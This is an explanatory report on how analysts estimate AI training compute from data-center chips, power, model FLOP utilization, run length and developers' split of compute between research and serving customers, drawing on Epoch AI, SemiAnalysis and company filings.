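H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. It doesn't account for how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read that memory (its bandwidth), how fast chips can exchange data, or how well the software works.

Chips with the same H100-equivalent (H100e) rating can differ widely in memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 950PR at 1 quadrillion 8-bit FLOP/s each, or about 0.5 H100e, but the 950DT reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes per second and the 950PR at only 1.6.

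Memory bandwidth matters most for inference. A model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chips must reread its parameters from memory for each piece, so they often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. ChinaTalk gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with U.S. export controls. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic rate but unusually high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than the H100 at inference. A site with 100,000 H20s would still be listed at only 15,000 H100e.

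Epoch and ChinaTalk both describe H100e as a unit for training. It works well for estimating the size of a training run, but less well for adding up all the computing in a country. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100e, in which about 1.5 million H20s account for only 224,000. Counting each H20 as one H100, which would be reasonable for inference, would raise the total to about 4.1 million.

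Even for training, two sites with the same H100e can deliver different amounts of useful computing. A large run splits the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle. An H100 can exchange data with the seven others in its server at 450 gigabytes per second, while connections between servers are generally slower. The second formula accounts for this idle time through utilization, so an analyst who assumes the same utilization for every type of chip will miss the difference between sites.

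Software is the largest unknown for Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes it as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. ChinaTalk says it is also uncertain whether Chinese chips reach their advertised specifications. Horinger's 81,000 H100e is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what the installed chips could do, since they may train a model more slowly than 81,000 H100s would.

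### Inferring the chips from the owner and the date

When an owner hasn't disclosed which chips a building contains, Epoch assumes they are the accelerators the owner was acquiring one quarter before the building opened. The quarter allows for the time between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in the first quarter of 2026, Epoch assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

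The purchase records are themselves estimates. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' figures and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it assigns 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. For Huawei, Epoch AI takes sales volumes from outside analysts and assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. The inference for a Chinese site with Huawei chips therefore depends more on the date than on the owner.

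None of this shows which chips are in a particular building. The problem is clearest with Google, which buys Nvidia chips as well as making its own TPUs. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 GB200s, and one industry analyst has claimed that a shortage of TPUs forced it to buy many Nvidia GPUs. Mistaking one kind of chip for the other may cause only a modest error. Epoch lists the newest building in Omaha at 111,000 H100e on 79 MW. If it were filled with GB200s or GB300s instead of TPUs, it would provide between 88,000 and 96,000 H100e.

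A wrong date can matter more, because Nvidia's customers switch generations quickly. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10%. A building with 100 MW of IT power would provide about 121,000 H100e with GB200s and 69,000 with H100s. If an owner whose latest purchases were GB200s filled a new building with H100s it already had, an estimate based on those purchases would be about 75% too high.

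Huawei's customers went through a similar change, from the 910B to the 910C, which provides more than twice the H100e. SemiAnalysis put production at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The first building at Horinger opened in June 2025, so its chips would date from around the time of the switch.

Omaha shows what happens when a site grows over several years. Epoch gives each of its buildings the same IT power:

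| Building | Opening | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

None of these buildings matches the site's average of 840 H100e per MW. The figures in the last two rows also depend on chips that are not yet in use. To reach 304,000 H100e, Building 4 would need to provide over 50% more computing per megawatt than Vera Rubin, so that forecast depends as much on Google's chip design as on the building.

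Epoch AI has already revised the earlier rows. In June 2026, it listed the first two buildings at 65,000 H100e together and all three at 140,000. By September, it had raised those figures to 88,000 and 199,000, increases of 35% and 42%. The power estimate, the assumed chips or both may have changed. The power estimate is also somewhat doubtful, since 79 MW per building is far below the 210.5 MW of cooling capacity that Epoch found at one of them. Spare cooling capacity could explain part of the gap, as could computers that do other work.

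Owners can also move or replace chips after a building opens. Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from about 280,000 H100e in July 2025 to 210,000 in September, then returned to 280,000 in November. The owner may have moved chips to another site and brought in new ones, or the site may have temporarily lost power. A method that fixes the chip type at the opening date would miss a replacement unless the owner announced it or the cooling equipment changed.

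Epoch estimates how many chips xAI owned from the capacity of xAI's data centers, so using that figure to determine which chips are in Colossus 2 would be circular. Its figures for Amazon's chips also draw partly on its analysis of Amazon's sites. To avoid circularity, Epoch uses only the ownership data that don't depend on its data center estimates. For Colossus 2, it relies on the GPU counts in SpaceX's stock market filing.

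### Horinger and the partly empty building

At Horinger, Epoch had to judge when each building started operating and how many of its racks were full.

Land clearing for Huawei's Horinger campus began in October 2023 in three zones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes satellite images of villages demolished to make way for data centers. Only the West and South zones have enough cooling for AI servers, so Epoch leaves out the North. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has "hypernode" servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which suggests that much of the site is for AI.

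Satellite images can show small signs that a building is running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan appears with colored fringes. In June 2025, Building 1 was structurally complete and some of its cooling towers had these fringes, so Epoch counted it as operational. Water vapor above the towers in March 2026 suggested it was still running.

At that point Building 4 also had cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch waited to count it until May, when construction was finished, some fans were spinning and cars were parked in front. It counted Building 5 in August, again because construction was finished and fans were moving.

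The opening dates for the next two buildings are Epoch's estimates. According to a local government notice, Building 2 passed a completion step around September 23, 2026. Epoch added three months to install the servers, which gives late December. Building 6 was still under construction in August. Epoch projects that it will open in February 2028, based on earlier buildings that took about two years and a similar Huawei building in Wuhu that it expects to take 550 days.

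Fans and vapor show that some equipment inside is giving off heat, but not how many racks are full, especially as only some fans were visibly moving. Epoch therefore uses a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76%. This is an average for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus, and Epoch applies it to all of Huawei's buildings. Building 6, for example, can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators, so Epoch assumes it will hold 76,000.

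The megawatts listed for the site also seem to include the occupancy rate. Cottier and Bye put the campus at up to 286 MW of IT capacity for AI. Multiplying by 0.76 gives 217 MW, and Epoch lists 216 MW for the date when the fourth building opens. If so, the 170 MW for the three buildings now running is an estimate of the power their installed equipment needs, and the buildings could support about 224 MW. Multiplying 170 MW by 0.76 would then apply the reduction twice.

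Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the resulting chip count as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. It also puts the performance of a 910C at 76% of an H100's, which matches the other 76% figure only by coincidence.

Epoch used two figures from Xataka as checks, 304 MW for the site's substation and 230 MW for its backup generators. If the substation supplies all four AI buildings, they could use 286 MW of IT power only with a peak PUE of 1.06 or less, which is unlikely. With 216 MW, the peak PUE could be as high as 1.41. The lower figure therefore fits the substation much better, but this check can't show whether the racks are partly empty or the original estimate of cooling capacity was too high.

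The occupancy rate is the least reliable number in the calculation because it is an average for a whole development zone. That average includes other companies' buildings, some of which may have been open for longer or have different customers. Huawei's three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e if full and about 53,000 at 50% occupancy. Assuming the wrong chip would cause an even larger error, since 170 MW of GB200s would provide about 206,000 H100e.

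Comparing Bayin Ulanqab with Horinger gives a rough idea of the error that remains even when the chips are known. Bayin Ulanqab uses nearly the same accelerators but has 17% more H100e per MW, and the few older 910Bs at Horinger can explain only a small part of the difference.

Building 6 should further lower Horinger's ratio of H100e to megawatts. Epoch expects it to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per MW, compared with roughly 450 to 500 for the earlier buildings. Epoch assumes that Huawei will install the Ascend 950DT, which has a lower 8-bit rate than the 910C. Assuming that newer chips do more arithmetic per watt would therefore overestimate the building's computing capacity.

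### Shortages of chips and shortages of power

In China, chips seem to be harder to get than racks, so racks are more likely to sit empty than chips are to sit in storage. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even at home. One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that accelerators need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

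Data center buildings in China can go up quickly. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where the energy company Envision finished the first 120 MW in less than a year. SemiAnalysis, whose researchers visited the site, put the cost at about a fifth that of comparable U.S. projects.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, may end up with more power than its chips can use. TechNode (2026) reports that it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. The full project's target is a gigawatt. At the power per chip implied by Epoch's projection for Horinger's Building 6, 160,000 chips would need roughly 280 MW, so converting the full gigawatt into chips would overestimate the installation by a factor of three or more.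 The 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger has today. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

In the United States, power equipment has more often been the scarce item. Tom's Hardware has reported gas turbine delivery estimates as late as 2030. At Colossus 2, the first chillers were in place by September 8, 2025, but Epoch AI found that the turbines were not fully connected and assigned the site no computing capacity until October 19. Satellite images can't show whether GPUs were sitting idle inside during those six weeks.

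If chips sit waiting for power, an estimate can also assign the site too new a generation, because the chips are older at startup than the one-quarter lag implies.

The latest forecast for Colossus 2 covers only its power. *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects the site's capacity to rise from 0.4 GW in January to as much as 2.4 GW by the end of the year, based on how fast SpaceX is installing power equipment. To use that power, SpaceX would still have to buy and install GPUs, about 440,000 for each gigawatt of IT power at the GB300's ratio.

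## From installed chips to training FLOP

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If it could hold that rate for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would do 1.7 × 10^27 operations. Training runs get only a fraction of this, which is the model FLOP utilization (MFU) in the second formula. In 100 days, the site does 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP of training at an MFU of 35% and 1.9 × 10^26 at 11%. Training Grok 4, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take the site 84 days at 35% and 266 days at 11%.

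These results assume that every chip works on the same run. Even then, an analyst has to choose an MFU and a run length, and developers rarely publish either.

### What MFU measures

A developer can calculate the MFU of a language model from its training speed:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training FLOP per token is about six times the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of the six to processing the token, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the other four to working out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. For example, Reflection's Beam model has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, according to the *Beam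 Model Technical Report* (2026).

Developers differ on whether to count the FLOP used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes it, and it makes up 22% of the FLOP for a model of about 8 billion parameters reading 8,192 tokens at a time. Reflection leaves it out because it was only about 2% of the compute in Beam's pre-training. A difference of a few percentage points between two developers' MFUs may therefore come from how they count FLOP.

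The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen is different from model FLOP utilization (MFU). It usually shows how much of the time a GPU was running any program, so a GPU that spends an hour waiting for data from other GPUs can show 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) records the two separately for this reason. News reports often don't distinguish them. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* gives an average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of cloud clusters, using data from Cast AI, which sells software for managing such clusters. Cast AI used the figure to argue that customers rent far more capacity than they use. It doesn't measure how well a large training run uses its chips.

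Power draw is also a poor guide to MFU. H100 servers often draw about three-quarters of their rated power during training, but few large runs reach 50% MFU. Dummy calculations like Meta's increase power draw without increasing MFU.

MFU usually leaves out the time when a run has stopped. Reflection accounts for that time separately with "goodput", the share of a run's total time spent on training steps that went into the final model. A cluster can have a high goodput and a low MFU if it runs slowly but without interruption.

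### What keeps MFU low

Even a GPU that is never idle can't sustain its peak rate. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran large matrix multiplications continuously on an H100. The chip's power and temperature controls held its clock speed to an average of 1,352 MHz, whereas Nvidia calculates the peak rate at 1,830 MHz. The lower clock speed alone limits the chip to 74% of its peak rate.

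Much of the rest goes to communication, because developers split a large model over many GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an overhead of 10 to 15% for one common way of splitting with 64 GPUs. Another way is to arrange the GPUs in a line, each holding a few layers of the model. The later GPUs sit idle until the earlier ones finish, and with four stages this idle time takes about 15 to 25%. Assigning servers to a job at random on a 512-GPU cluster can also congest the network and make the job two to three times slower.

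Memory limits also add training time. When GPUs run short of memory, they can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. MFU doesn't count these extra operations because the model doesn't require them. Reflection avoided recalculation in Beam's pre-training but needed it for reinforcement learning on long texts.

Since the GPUs work in step, a few slow ones hold up the rest. Reflection graded the servers in each rack and trained on the best 16 of 18. The other two were spares that did less important work until a main server failed. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 GPUs, which would fill exactly 96 racks at 64 GPUs each. If it used 96 racks, they held 6,912 GPUs in total, and an outsider who counted all of them would overestimate the number used for pre-training by 12.5%.

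Software can matter as much as hardware. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. It made the GPUs wait for extra checks whenever they exchanged data, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. Patel and Nishball found that newer Nvidia software raised utilization for GPT-3 training on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% of the 16-bit peak during 2024.

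### Published values and the precision trap

H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, but most published MFUs use the 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Multiplying a 16-bit MFU by the 8-bit peak therefore doubles the estimate. If a developer reports an MFU of 35% of 16-bit peak, each H100 does 0.35 × 9.89 × 10^14, or 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. An analyst who multiplies 35% by the 1.979 × 10^15 in the H100e definition gets 6.9 × 10^14 instead. For the site with 100,000 H100e, this error raises the 100-day total from 3.0 × 10^26 to 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

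To avoid this, the analyst can halve the MFU or use the 16-bit peak. The training precision doesn't determine which peak the MFU refers to. For example, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* reports MFU relative to the 16-bit peak for a model trained partly with 4-bit numbers. According to the paper, such a value measures training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are.

The table converts several published values to the 8-bit basis used for H100e. The last column shows the training FLOP that 100,000 H100e would produce at each value over 100 days without interruptions.

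| Training | Chips | MFU and its basis | MFU, 8-bit basis | FLOP in 100 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's own run (2024) | 16,000 H100s | 41%, 16-bit | 21% | 3.5 × 10^26 | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 576–2,304 H100s | 54%, 16-bit | 27% | 4.6 × 10^26 | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, benchmark | 576–2,304 H100s | 43%, 8-bit | 43% | 7.4 × 10^26 | Patel and Nishball |
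| Llama 3 70B, benchmark | 2,048 H100s | 35.5%, 8-bit | 36% | 6.1 × 10^26 | Patel and Nishball |
| 608 jobs at Nvidia, average | 8–5,888 H100s | 25%, 16-bit | 13% | 2.1 × 10^26 | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 21%, 16-bit | 10.5% | 1.8 × 10^26 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

MFU alone can mislead, as the two benchmarks of Llama 3 405B show. The 8-bit version has the lower MFU but trains 1.6 times as fast, because each GPU does about 8.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with 5.3 × 10^14 in the 16-bit version.

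An MFU of 35% on the 8-bit basis is therefore close to what Nvidia's engineers get in benchmarks of Llama models. Those models use all their parameters for every token, which suits GPUs. Mixtures of experts tend to have lower MFU because the GPUs have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture of experts, on 1,024 GPUs in 8-bit precision. That is 19% of the H100's 8-bit peak, or 37% of its 16-bit peak.

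On GB200s and GB300s, the same software processed about three times as many tokens per GPU as on H100s. Their 8-bit peak is about 2.5 times the H100's, which implies an MFU of roughly 22%. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on GB200 racks because the machines were unreliable and the software immature. That is no longer true, as Pedersen and colleagues have analyzed 711 hours of pre-training on 6,144 GB200s.

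That run mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so no single peak applied. Nvidia used an average of the peaks, weighted by the FLOP at each precision. If half the FLOP on a GB200 were 16-bit, with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and half were 8-bit, with a peak of 5 × 10^15, the combined peak would be 3.3 × 10^15, which is below the midpoint because the slower half takes longer. Several times, engineers looking for a fault switched the whole run to 16-bit. Training speed stayed about the same, but MFU went up because the peak went down.

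The 608 Nvidia jobs varied widely around their average. The 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35% of 16-bit peak, while the nine jobs on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%. An internal research group ran these jobs, and a company's flagship model probably gets more tuning. But low values seem common even among people with strong reasons to use GPUs well. A separate review of Nvidia's internal clusters found a training MFU of about 20% over two weeks. Pedersen and colleagues say people consider 35 to 50% healthy.

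Developers can also miscalculate their own MFU. One 288-GPU job at Nvidia had a reported MFU of 54%, which would have made it one of the most efficient in the company, but the chips' built-in counters showed 26%. The training software's formula used too large a size for the model's experts, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. With the right formula, the reported MFU fell to 18%.

### The 11% attributed to xAI

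In April 2026, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo from Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who had become president of xAI. He called the company's training performance "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The Information then reported, citing a person who had seen the data in a memo, that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, when the company had some 500,000 Nvidia GPUs.

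It is unclear from the public accounts which peak rate xAI used, what it was training, and at which site. If the 11% refers to the 8-bit peak, it equals 22% of the 16-bit peak, about the same as for Beam's pre-training and Nvidia's fleet. If it refers to the 16-bit peak, it equals 5.5% of the 8-bit peak, which is the rate used with H100e, and the 100-day total for 100,000 H100e falls from 1.9 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

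The 11% may also be an average over all of xAI's GPUs, including idle ones. The Information notes that training work comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. If 30% of the GPUs were training at 37% utilization and the rest were idle, the average would be 11%. An analyst who multiplied that 11% by a training share of 30% would be adjusting for the idle chips twice.

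Each retelling has simplified the comparison with 40%. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that 11% was appallingly low, but also that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%, which makes 40% closer to a ceiling than an average. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* instead reports that Meta and Google typically run at 40% or above.

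The mix of chips in Colossus 1 can't account for much of the gap, though Tom's Hardware offers it as an explanation, based on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. The site has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, and in a joint run the GB200s would have to wait for the slower chips. The H100s and H200s have the same arithmetic rate, so together they come to 200,000 H100e, and the GB200s add 50,000. If every GB200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the site would work like 220,000 H100e instead of 250,000, which would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%.

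Network problems could have lowered MFU further. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says SpaceX tried to join Colossus 1 with two sites more than ten miles away in one training cluster, but delays between the sites and outdated network equipment held the effort back. We don't know whether the 11% comes from that attempt. The figure is evidence that a large, well-funded developer can have a very low MFU, but it isn't precise enough to use for any particular site.

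### Run length and interruptions

Disclosed training runs have mostly been shorter than 100 days. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days. Midtraining, which mainly taught the model to handle longer texts, added about four days, and reinforcement learning took around four weeks. The 711 hours at Nvidia come to about 30 days. Training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens requires about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 16,000 H100s about 65 days at 41% of 16-bit peak without interruptions.

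A developer can train for longer, but this keeps the chips from other projects for longer, delays the product, and leaves the model's design fixed while competitors adopt better ones. Waiting for better software can also be worthwhile. At the speeds Patel and Nishball measured, H100s running December 2024 software could finish in under eight months a training run that would take a year with January 2024 software.

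There is also a limit to how much adding GPUs can shorten a run. If a developer spreads the same amount of text per step over more GPUs, each GPU does less computation between data exchanges, so MFU falls. In the Llama 3 405B benchmarks, the text per step increases with the size of the cluster, which is why MFU hardly changes between 576 and 2,304 GPUs. But if the text per step grows too large, the model learns less from each token.

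Interruptions reduce how much training compute a run of a given length can complete. During Beam's pre-training, the job recovered 103 times, or about once every 4.7 hours, not counting 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Training typically resumed within 9.7 minutes but took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before returning to full speed.

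Goodput was 77% over the whole run. It rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection relaunched the job with fixes to its failure detection and other software. The slow restarts also lowered the average MFU from 21% to 18%. The second formula uses the time from the start of a run to its end, so the value to use for Beam is 18% × 77%, or about 14% of the 16-bit peak.

Reflection disclosed enough to check this conversion. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware estimate is within 9% of that: 6,144 GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, running for 21.9 days at 14% utilization including interruptions, give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the steady MFU of 21% and ignoring interruptions would give 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 64% more than the estimate from parameters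 and tokens.

An outside analyst's estimate would probably be less accurate. The 6,144 GB300s count as about 15,400 H100e, which would perform 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilization over 21.9 days. This is six times the true figure for pre-training and above the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the analyst would have known the exact chip model, chip count and run length.

### Reinforcement learning

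The formula works best for pre-training, in which the GPUs process a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks by writing answers or computer programs. Software or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the chips spend their time generating attempts. Reflection had between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for each GPU that was updating Beam's parameters.

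Generating text takes only two operations per parameter for each token, since the model isn't learning during this step. It also uses the chips inefficiently, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. The tasks themselves add delays. Beam had to run programs in test environments spread over more than 20 clusters, and the GPUs updating the model depended on a steady supply of finished attempts. The GPUs generating text also had to pause whenever they received new parameters.

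Reinforcement learning took more chip time than any other part of Beam's training, but probably far fewer FLOP than pre-training. It used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or some 294,000 GPU-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training. Reflection generated over 100 million attempts. If they averaged 20,000 tokens each and the model was trained on all of them, generating them took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP and training on them about 2.8 × 10^23, for a total of 11% of pre-training. Even at 100,000 tokens each, the total would be only 56% of pre-training, and utilization over the four weeks would be about 3% of the 16-bit peak. These estimates leave out attention, which takes more compute in long texts, so the real figures would be somewhat higher.

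An analyst who applied Beam's pre-training MFU to all the chip time would conclude that reinforcement learning took more than twice as many FLOP as pre-training. Companies' statements about their models can also leave unclear whether "compute" means chip time or FLOP. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it implied that it used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If it meant chip time, which seems likely, reinforcement learning would have taken far fewer FLOP than pre-training.

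Even with complete records, people could disagree about the total training compute. A narrow count includes only the operations that update the parameters. Including the operations that generated the text the model learned from raises the count by a third, since generating text takes two operations for every six used to learn from it. A broader count would also include attempts the developer discarded and the computation used by any other models that scored them. Reflection used a separate judge model for some tasks, and later trained Beam to imitate several specialized versions of itself, which also had to process the text. Regulators who set a threshold in FLOP have to decide which of these operations count toward it.

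## Inference, experiments and other users: the share left for a training run

At a site with 100,000 H100e, a 100-day training run at an MFU of 35% totals 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP if it uses all the chips, but 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP if it uses only a tenth of them. Satellite images and permits don't show this share. Most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts, which break down dollars rather than chips.

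### What developers use their chips for

Developers run finished models for paying and non-paying customers. They run experiments and smaller training runs to test ideas before committing to a large one, and some of these produce models they never release. They also use existing models to write text, called synthetic data, for new models to learn from. The final training run produces the model the developer releases.

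"Inference" can mean running a model for any purpose or only running it to serve customers. Generating synthetic data is inference in the first sense, but analysts usually count it as research and development (R&D). Most of the chips in Beam's reinforcement learning were doing inference, so a site can run mostly inference while its owner is training a model.

Asked how OpenAI divides its computing between training and inference, Peter Hoeschele, who runs the company's Stargate data center team, rejected the distinction. According to Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, he said that OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point, but that its models are now essentially in constant training. If training never stops, an analyst has trouble defining both the length of a run and its share of the chips.

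### OpenAI's spending in 2024

In the best-known breakdown, now two years old, Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Citing Epoch, Dwarkesh writes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that inference took roughly a quarter of OpenAI's total computing budget in 2024. On these estimates, final runs accounted for about 7% of the total budget.

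Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from press reports and estimated the cost of each final run itself. It included models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, and left out the "derisking" runs that prepared for them. OpenAI owned few chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computing it used. The R&D total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* cites reported amounts for 2024 of $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research computing. If R&D computing cost the sum of these, $4 billion, instead of $5 billion, final runs took 12 to 13% of it.

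These are shares of a year's spending. The second formula needs the share of chips that a run occupies while it lasts, which is higher:

Share during the run = share of the year's chip time × 365 / run length in days

If OpenAI had spent the whole 7% on one 100-day run, and its fleet had stayed the same size all year, the run would have occupied about 26% of its chips. OpenAI trained several models, which lowers the share for each. But its fleet tripled in power during 2024, so a run early in the year would have taken a larger share of the chips than the same run in December.

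Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Denain and Wu used the second formula in reverse to estimate the cost of a final run. They divided a model's training FLOP by the GPU's peak rate and its MFU to get the GPU time, then multiplied that by a rental price. A model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP on H800s (an H100 variant with the same arithmetic rate) at an MFU of 25% would need about 3.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu used MFUs of roughly 15 to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, so the cost could range from $3.6 million to $17 million.

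MiniMax's result also depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Excluding Hailuo's training runs lowers the share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. All three companies nevertheless spent most of their R&D computing budgets on work other than final training runs.

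Denain and Wu caution that a run's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for more of the FLOP than of the spending. This matters less for the training share, because the second formula applies MFU separately and requires only the fraction of chips. Dollars are a fair substitute for chip time as long as every chip-hour costs about the same.

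### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

OpenAI has shifted toward inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that the company split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025.

Two rough checks support an even split. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that inference costs were set to quadruple that year. Starting from about $1.7 billion in 2024, that would bring them to $6.7 billion, or 42% of the cloud spending. The Decoder also reported an adjusted gross margin of 33%, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. On revenue of about $13 billion, serving customers would have cost about $8.7 billion, equal to 54% of the cloud spending, though that cost may include more than computing.

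OpenAI's audited accounts are easier to misread, because they show the research share of its spending, not of its chips. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion of its $34 billion on research and development. That exceeds its entire cloud bill, so it must include other costs, such as staff. The resulting 56% share of spending is close to Epoch's estimate only by coincidence.

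The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, took at most another 7%. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so that share includes some inference too.

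The Swedish article *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, in Dagens PS, relays a Financial Times report that about 25% of Anthropic's capacity goes to paying customers. This may be the same accounting ratio as the 27% in different words, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | R&D and internal use | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
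| OpenAI, 2024 | about 25% | about 75% | Dollars | Dwarkesh, citing Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% | Not specified, probably dollars | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 40% | about 60% | Dollars | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 49%, including free use | at least 51% | Dollars | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 34%, including free use | at least 66% | Dollars | Tom's Hardware |
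| Anthropic, reported in November 2026 | about 25%, paying customers only | about 75% | "Capacity", possibly dollars | Dagens PS |

Anthropic's inference share fell while its revenue rose fourteenfold, so a developer with fast-growing sales doesn't necessarily use a larger share of its chips to serve customers. The share may have fallen further since. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* puts second-quarter computing costs at 48% of $11.6 billion in revenue, or about $5.6 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts third-quarter costs at nearly $10 billion. Computing costs thus rose by almost 80%, while revenue rose by about 45%. Part of the increase in costs may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

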